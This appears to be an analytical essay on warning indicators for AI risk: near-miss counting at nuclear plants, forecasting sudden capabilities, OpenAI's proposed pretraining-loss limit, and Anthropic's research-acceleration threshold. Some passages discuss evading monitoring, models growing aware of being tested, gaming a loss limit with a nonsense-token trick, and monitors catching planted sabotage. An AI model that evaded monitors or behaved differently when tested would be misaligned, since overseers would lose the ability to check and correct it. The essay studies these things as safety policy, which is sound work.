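The objection is correct about the detection rate, which nobody can measure without events. But researchers can often estimate the false-alarm rate from the many cases in which nothing happened. Suppose the past 20 years were all harmless, and an indicator would have given a warning in 12 of them. Its false-alarm rate is then around 60 percent. Even if the indicator were certain to catch a catastrophe, a warning would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This limit would be too low if the earlier warnings were about a slow process that is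 still under way. Without a detection rate, it is also hard to know how much reassurance to take from the absence of a warning.

Milder events of the same kind can supply some of the missing evidence. *Failing Banks* (2025) tested whether signs of weakness that predict the failure of single banks also predict waves of failures. For each year, the researchers used only earlier data to estimate every bank's risk of failure, then averaged the estimates. The averages predicted the actual failure rate well, including jumps during major banking crises. In this case, the severe events were largely many single failures happening at once, and the same weaknesses lay behind both.

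Seismologists also rely mostly on small events to test forecasts of large ones. Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so of 600 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, only about six will reach magnitude 6. A model can therefore score well almost entirely by forecasting earthquakes that do little damage. The standard ETAS model assumes that the size of the next earthquake does not depend on what came before. If that is correct, small earthquakes are a fair test for large ones. But if large earthquakes have a distinctive build-up, a test made up mostly of small ones would reveal little about it.

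Another option is to break the route to catastrophe into steps and test each one. If a disaster requires a power cut, then a generator failure, then a mistake by the operators, engineers can study all three without a disaster. But CAST shows that this method can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but it was wrong to conclude that the drugs would save lives, because nobody had allowed for another way the drugs could cause death.

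### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines near misses with this kind of chain. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how its precursor programme calculates the probability that an equipment failure or other incident at a nuclear plant would have led to reactor core damage. For an incident such as a power cut, this is the probability that everything else needed to protect the core would have failed too. For a broken part, it is the increase in the probability of core damage during the time the part was out of action.

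In an example with invented numbers, one of a plant's two emergency generators is broken for three months. The chance of losing outside power in that time is 1 in 100, the chance that the other generator then fails is 1 in 50, and the chance that operators can't restore power in time is 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage, nearly all of it due to the broken generator. That is well above one in a million, the threshold the programme usually uses to call something a precursor. If the two generators share a faulty part, however, the chance that the second also fails might be 1 in 2, which would make the risk 25 times as high. Much of the work is therefore deciding which failures are independent.

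*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. But two of the 74 account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The number of near misses could therefore fall while the danger rises, and anyone who counts incidents without weighing them by risk could get the trend wrong.

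The precursor count is less consistent than it looks, because the threshold for some incidents varies from plant to plant. In 2024 it included a power cut at the South Texas plant with a 4 in a million chance of core damage, but excluded a transformer fire at the Waterford plant with a higher chance, 6 in a million.

The programme also depends on what plants report and what inspectors find. It starts from the event reports that plants file, but Waterford had filed none for a generator failure in October 2024. That failure became one of the year's ten precursors through an inspection finding. In other cases the programme takes its risk estimate from inspections, which are partly about whether the plant was at fault. After a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC decided that the plant's performance had not been deficient, which left the incident without a final risk estimate.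 The programme's staff had to do their own analysis, which confirmed a precursor at both reactors.

Hunter's most doubtful step is to conclude from the lack of a significant upward trend that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. With only two serious precursors in ten years, almost no trend could be significant. Chance alone would put both in the second half of the decade one time in four, so even that pattern would not be significant. Precursors involving emergency generators also showed no significant trend, although the 16 in the past three years tie the record for any three-year period.

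Finally, nobody can check the calculated probabilities directly against accidents. Suppose the probabilities for a decade's precursors add up to 0.01 expected accidents. A decade without an accident fits that figure, but it would also be 90 percent likely if the true risk were ten times as high. The estimates are credible mainly because engineers have a list of the barriers between an incident and a damaged core, and records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. People who collect AI incidents have no comparable list of barriers to loss of control, so they can count near misses but can't yet say how near they were.

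## Whether AI capabilities appear suddenly or can be predicted

AI models have already passed many smaller milestones, so researchers can check whether anyone predicted them. The answer affects every if-then commitment. If a capability grows gradually, a developer can measure it while it is still weak and prepare safeguards in time. But if it appears all at once, every earlier model scores zero, and the developer can't tell from those scores whether the capability will appear in the next model or ten models later.

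### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit sums, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better than chance. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computing power, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested. Experts had misjudged what a larger model could do because scores had stayed flat as GPT-3 got bigger.

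*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed cases involved one of two scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The paper rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong and found that it improved smoothly with model size. When the paper used more test questions, even the small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

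The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a task takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 to 95 percent halves the error rate each time, which is steady progress. But on a test with 50 such tasks, a model at 80 percent would more often than not score zero and look incapable.

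Smooth progress per step doesn't remove the danger. If an attacker needs all 20 steps to work, the right-hand column matters most, and its rise from 1 to 82 percent is real. The per-step success rates in the left-hand column give evaluators something to measure before that rise. To use them, evaluators have to know what the steps are, score each one separately and check that the formula applies, since Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real steps aren't independent.

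An average over the steps can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose a model gets 19 of the steps right 99 percent of the time but the remaining one only 5 percent of the time. Its average is 94 percent, which the formula would turn into a 31 percent chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 4 percent. If the next model gets the hard step right 95 percent of the time, the average rises only to 99 percent, while the chance of completing the task rises to 78 percent.

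### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some sudden jumps in ability don't seem to result from how tests are scored. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam tests, the researchers also tried smooth scores, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and the threshold remained.

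Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so this is a change of slope more than a leap. One of the smooth scores began to improve before that threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that this need not reflect real progress on the task. People who propose capping pretraining loss as a safety limit could use a fixed threshold, but 2.2 is specific to one set of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews research finding that loss tracks capability as long as the data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in other comparisons, models with nearly identical loss have performed quite differently.

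Whether and when a model acquires a capability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On a test of adding long numbers, the models split into distinct better and worse groups, even on a smooth score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of several model sizes. The same capability appeared at different points in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

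An average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly even if each run jumps, just as the average health of ten lakes declines gradually if each lake collapses at a different pollution level. A developer that trains its largest model only once will see the jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors are probably right about most of the early examples, but their explanation doesn't cover jumps within individual runs.

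### Curves fitted to smaller models

Researchers usually forecast a capability by training a series of small models, plotting their scores against the computing power used, and extending the curve. This works well for pretraining loss but much less well for test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites one result that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found scores that changed direction, followed no trend or rose suddenly, and warns that a curve that works in one experimental set-up may fail in another.

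Better curve-fitting makes forecasts somewhat more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend the curves, and its forecasts for 66 tasks had a mean error of 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. Even with a low mean error, the forecast could still be far off for the particular task used to judge a catastrophic threshold.

Curve-fitting breaks down when all the small models score close to zero, because almost any curve fits a row of zeros. In the terms used earlier, the point at which scores take off isn't identifiable. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by making the test easier. They showed models part of a worked solution to each problem, so that even weak models got some answers right, and found that scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, their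 curve is

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of the computing power, H is the size of the hint, the βs are numbers fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, though the full version has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Since C and H are part of the same sum, a hint can raise the score as much as extra computing power would. Suppose that revealing a quarter of the solution helps as much as ten times the computing power. A model that solves half the problems when it sees half of each solution would then need about 100 times the computing power to do as well without hints. To forecast a large model's score without hints, the researchers set H to zero.

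Their most impressive result used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model, given the solution, influences each word the weaker model writes. Using only models near the bottom of the scale, they forecast how a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power would score on a test of school maths problems. The larger model scored 25.9 percent. The forecast was within 3 points of that, while a standard curve was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score close to 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

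This is the best evidence so far that researchers can forecast a capability while small models still score near zero. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of their curve after looking at data from whole model families, including the large models they then forecast, which is easier than forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet. The method is also sensitive to random variation between training runs. When they used one training run at each size instead of several, the average error in the school-maths forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. They haven't tried the method on safety tests. It requires a verified solution to every problem, and for some dangerous tasks nobody has a solution or it would be unsafe to write one down.

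### Bringing a capability forward

Another way to get a signal from a weak model is to train it on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a little extra training (fine-tuning) on a task makes the capability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear earlier still. They described the shift with the formula

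E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

where E is the pretraining loss at which the capability appears, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and c are fitted. They measured the shift for various values of D, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the point at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four tasks that larger models could already do, fitting the formula only to models with 3 billion parameters. All four predictions fell within the margin they had set. They then left out more and more of the stronger models to see how early they could predict a capability. On a broad exam and on school maths, they could do so using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power at which the capability appeared. On tests of common sense and grammar, they needed about half. If the computing power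 of the largest training runs doubled every nine months, that would give a year and a half of warning for the exam and maths, and eight or nine months for common sense and grammar, though better training methods would shorten both periods.

Snell and colleagues also predicted that a larger version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction. They caution that fine-tuning on a single task may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. Anyone who used the method to predict a dangerous capability would also have to train a model to have that capability.

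Researchers can also make forecasts during a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied how tiny language models learn to continue a passage by copying what followed the same words earlier. A simpler component that looks back one word forms first. In 30 runs, it typically appeared about 975 steps before the copying ability, or roughly 15 percent of the training run. Howe fixed a forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The forecasts were correct in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

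Howe also measured false alarms, which is unusual in this field, by setting up runs in which the copying ability could not develop. At first there were none. Howe then designed a training language in which looking back one word is useful in its own right, and the component that does this set off a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was blocked. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed the false alarms, but this fix depended on understanding how the model copies. For capabilities such as planning a cyberattack, nobody has a comparable list of components that must form first.

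According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers studying larger models have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation. They try to predict which passages a model will memorise, using smaller models or the early part of the same training run. This falls far short of predicting whether a model will be able to help someone make a weapon.

### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

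Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the leading models, but they can compare published scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted curves to the scores of about 100 public models. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but their models otherwise follow a common pattern. The curves could therefore predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. GPT-4 was already public, so the prediction about it was tested on past data.

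In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast the best models' test scores for January 2026, which later results could prove wrong. They started from ratings based on users' votes for the better of two answers. They extended the trend in the best models' ratings and converted the predicted ratings into test scores. On past data, this method was typically off by about 10 points.

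A survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
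| OSWorld (simple computer use) | – | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | – | 40% | 41% |

On the four tests scored in percent, the survey medians were off by 10 points on average. Assuming no progress would have given an average error of 30 to 40 points, depending on whether the starting scores include o3, a model that OpenAI had just announced. Respondents did slightly worse than the simple curve on the first two tests and far better on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is slightly biased against the curve, because the curve's forecast relied on data from evaluators who had made little effort to get the models' best performance. The RE-Bench outcome also covers only five of the seven tasks.

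Five tests provide less evidence than they seem to, because models that reason at length before answering improved rapidly that year and could have raised all five scores together. Pimpale and his co-authors had warned that such models might make their forecasts too low.

Dates proved harder to forecast than scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched them by the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues also expected a score of 90 percent on Cybench around December 2026, and April 2026 at the earliest. That April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored close to the maximum on Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The RE-Bench result fell within the forecast interval because the interval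 was almost eight years wide, and the Cybench result came at or before the earliest date forecast.

### Average scores and specific dangerous tasks

Forecasters can now predict average scores on existing tests about a year, or one model generation, ahead. The smoothest trends come from combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale and finds that the best ones have improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend could change if computing power grows more slowly or if AI speeds up AI research.

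Forecasters can't yet predict which specific dangerous task will become feasible, or when. Even a good forecast of average performance is not enough, because small errors in it become large ones over a long task. If forecasters expect a model to succeed at 95 percent of steps and it succeeds at 97 percent, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 54 percent instead of the expected 36 percent.

Mythos Preview shows how far the two can diverge. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a surprise, but a moderate one. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and asks them to turn each into a working attack. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice in 21 cases, while no other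 model did so even once in the same set-up, as Anthropic reports. (One other model succeeded twice with specialised tools.)

ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, and models since Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had started to make progress on some of the harder steps. This progress was a partial warning, but ExploitBench came out only after people had begun comparing Mythos Preview with its rivals, and many of the older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models.

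Biological risk also surprised many forecasters. The survey's median respondent put the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025 at 30 percent, and OpenAI did. A single event can't show that 30 percent was too low. The reasons respondents gave are better evidence of a mistake, because many didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI judges that they were wrong. Even so, the question was partly about what OpenAI would declare, and a developer may raise a rating because it can't rule a risk out.

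*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to forecast directly how much a model would improve people's performance at a harmful task, using a weighted sum of the model's scores on public tests. Researchers would work out the weights from trials that measure this improvement for earlier models. Each trial can take months, so there will be few of them. With ten public tests and trials of only three models, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the trial results perfectly, and they could give very different forecasts for the next model.

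Models trained with similar computing power can also differ widely depending on their later training, so a forecast of the average model may be the wrong target. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the best attainable score. That is more useful for safety, because one unusually capable model is enough to do harm.

The most promising approach is probably to split a dangerous task into steps, give today's models hints on the steps they fail, and register a forecast before training the next model. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest trying hints on safety tests. Developers would still have to choose the tasks in advance, and they would get no warning of a capability nobody had thought to test.

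## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

Pretraining loss, the quantity that developers minimise in the first stage of training, falls smoothly, even though specific capabilities can arrive in jumps. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing common limits on AI development partly on this loss. This would give developers an early measure of progress that doesn't require them to guess which dangerous tasks to test.

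### How loss is calculated

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the loss.

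Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a very short text probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 10 percent. Then

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

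A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, by giving likely tokens short codes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training compressors on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. If he is right, pretraining loss tracks the source of new capabilities more directly than test scores, which track some of the results.

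### What Pachocki proposed

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 percent.

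*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

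*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to tests that anyone can act on, and miss advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. It must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, but measurements far above it may not reveal where it is.

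Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second model is past a limit of 0.70. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this particular problem. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that they weren't yet making a specific proposal.

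OpenAI followed up on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They want the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. But as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, they specify neither the threshold nor how a developer would pass the check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, but a developer can't break a limit until someone sets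 a number for it.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

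The slow rate before the break averages an earlier fast drop and the long flat stretch that followed it. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, then hardly moved for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better than either.

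How soon OpenAI reaches the range that Pachocki considers transformative depends on which rate continues. Starting from 0.76:

| Yearly fall in loss | Source of the rate | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | METR's fit before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.04 | Rough average since GPT-4 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.156 | METR's fit after the break | 5 months | 6 months |

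Choosing between these rows requires explaining the break. The most worrying explanation is that AI now speeds up the research that lowers the loss, a possibility METR has also studied inside Anthropic. Better models would then help build still better ones, and even the last row might be too slow. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

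In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated. Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big step came some five or six months later, which is long enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. That seems right, since the timing fits and the explanation requires nothing that outsiders didn't already know. If it is correct, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the middle row of the table is the better guide. Evidence for a backlog wouldn't rule out some help from AI,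 however.

The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised about the shape of the graph. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The tests use code, and newer models train more heavily on code, so their scores may overstate their general progress. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That change could have made the flat stretch look flatter, but it came in 2024, so it can't have caused a sudden drop in 2026. If the new system used 5 percent fewer tokens for the same text, it would have hidden an improvement of about 0.045.

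OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing more data. Rescoring old and new models on fresh text of several kinds, with the loss calculated per character, would show whether the break is real. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs explain the drop. If they lie below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data. Distinguishing AI-assisted research from a backlog of human work would then require records of who or what produced each improvement, and when. Other developers' curves would also help, because a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't make a rival's loss fall faster.

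### Similar loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, each company measures loss on its own code, so their losses aren't on the same scale and only the slopes are comparable. However, splitting text into more tokens shrinks every loss and the slope by the same factor, so percentage falls would be a fairer comparison.

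Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. oaoage gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an overall index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
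|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan adds that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. He would rather track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic says it will share such data with OpenAI and others, but concedes its evidence is preliminary and circumstantial.

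In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that about half the progress in the best open models (35 to 75 percent) would have continued even if a limit had stopped pretraining loss from falling. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index to the loss of the underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens, and to the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which is some evidence against the worry about code.

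Ivanov concludes that a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models, which he doesn't take for granted. Progress might slow by less than half, because companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into later training. But it might also slow by more than half, because developers often train open models on the output of stronger models, and a limit that everyone obeyed would hold those stronger models back too. Later training may also bring diminishing returns if the underlying model never improves.

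### The case for a limit anyway

Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assessed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. After adding two objections of their own, they think this version would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that companies could game it by artificially raising a model's loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler ones are possible. For instance, a company could make a model give a tenth of its probability to nonsense tokens. This multiplies the probability of every correct token by 0.9 and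 adds 0.105 to the loss, so a loss of 0.68 would become about 0.79. The company could then undo the change to recover the original model.

Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training methods and data, and try to elicit any abilities a company had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases. Cases would be harder to judge when a company changes its training for reasons that might be legitimate, such as having the model predict several tokens at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Both can be right, and either way a limit would need someone outside the company to judge compliance. Pachocki's essay doesn't specify who that would be.

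The other objection is that unused progress would pile up. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. If a company broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed, capabilities could rise quickly to near where they would have been without it. Thieves could also steal and use the methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing down has this problem, and that it makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. The limit might also last, or developers might lift it gradually. Larsen and colleagues would favour the limit much more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

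This defence depends on what people do with the extra time. A year's delay is very useful if researchers spend it building better monitors, but much less useful if they spend it preparing for the limit to end. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss might not provide even a year's delay, so they want it used alongside other measures. They don't see its incompleteness as a reason to reject it, unless it displaces a better measure.

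### Which loss is dangerous

Loss has advantages as an indicator. It changes continuously, so evaluators don't see a series of zero scores followed by a sudden jump. Developers can also measure it at intervals during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and stop just short of a limit.

But nobody has shown which loss corresponds to which danger. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Du and colleagues did link the start of progress on some exams to a particular loss, but only for models trained on the same data. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few earlier models. He admits he doesn't know what capabilities will appear there and that developers may not be testing for them. Almost any impressive result in that range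 would therefore seem to confirm the forecast. To make it a prospective test, he would have to name capabilities in advance and predict that they won't appear at a loss above 0.70.

Pretraining loss has also failed to signal one important change. In 2025, OpenAI first rated a model "high" for biological and chemical risk, when most of its models still had about the same loss as GPT-4. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have seemed safely distant for most of the time that risk was growing.

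Developers could still use loss as a decision threshold, for example by stopping to check when it reaches 0.70. They would also need a second measure to cover later training and an equally definite condition for resuming. Almost any new monitor could meet the condition "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors". Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A usable milestone might require a monitor to catch 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, in trials that outsiders design and run. Those numbers are invented, but without a pass mark of this kind, each company could decide for itself when it had met the condition.

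## The disputed doubling of research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic stated on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. People inside and outside the company had been arguing for months about whether it had reached that threshold. They have left a fuller record than exists for any other claimed crossing, although outsiders can't see most of the best evidence.

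### What counts as a doubling

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
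- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up further.

The dispute is about the second route. Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally train with three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Under the policy, doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic had clarified this in April because an earlier wording could be read either way.

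Anthropic watches AI research in particular because rapid progress there could make every other danger in the policy arrive quickly. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the work of building still better AI. If each year's worth of progress lets researchers do the next year's worth 1.5 times as fast, even after allowing for the problems getting harder, the successive steps take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on. Any number of these steps would fit into three years unless a shortage of chips or some other limit slowed progress. If the problems instead get harder faster than the AI gets more helpful, so that each step goes 10 percent more slowly than the last, the steps take 12, 13.3 and 14.8 months, and there is no runaway acceleration. A company could see its pace double once in either case, which is why the policy's test also includes whether further acceleration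 seems likely.

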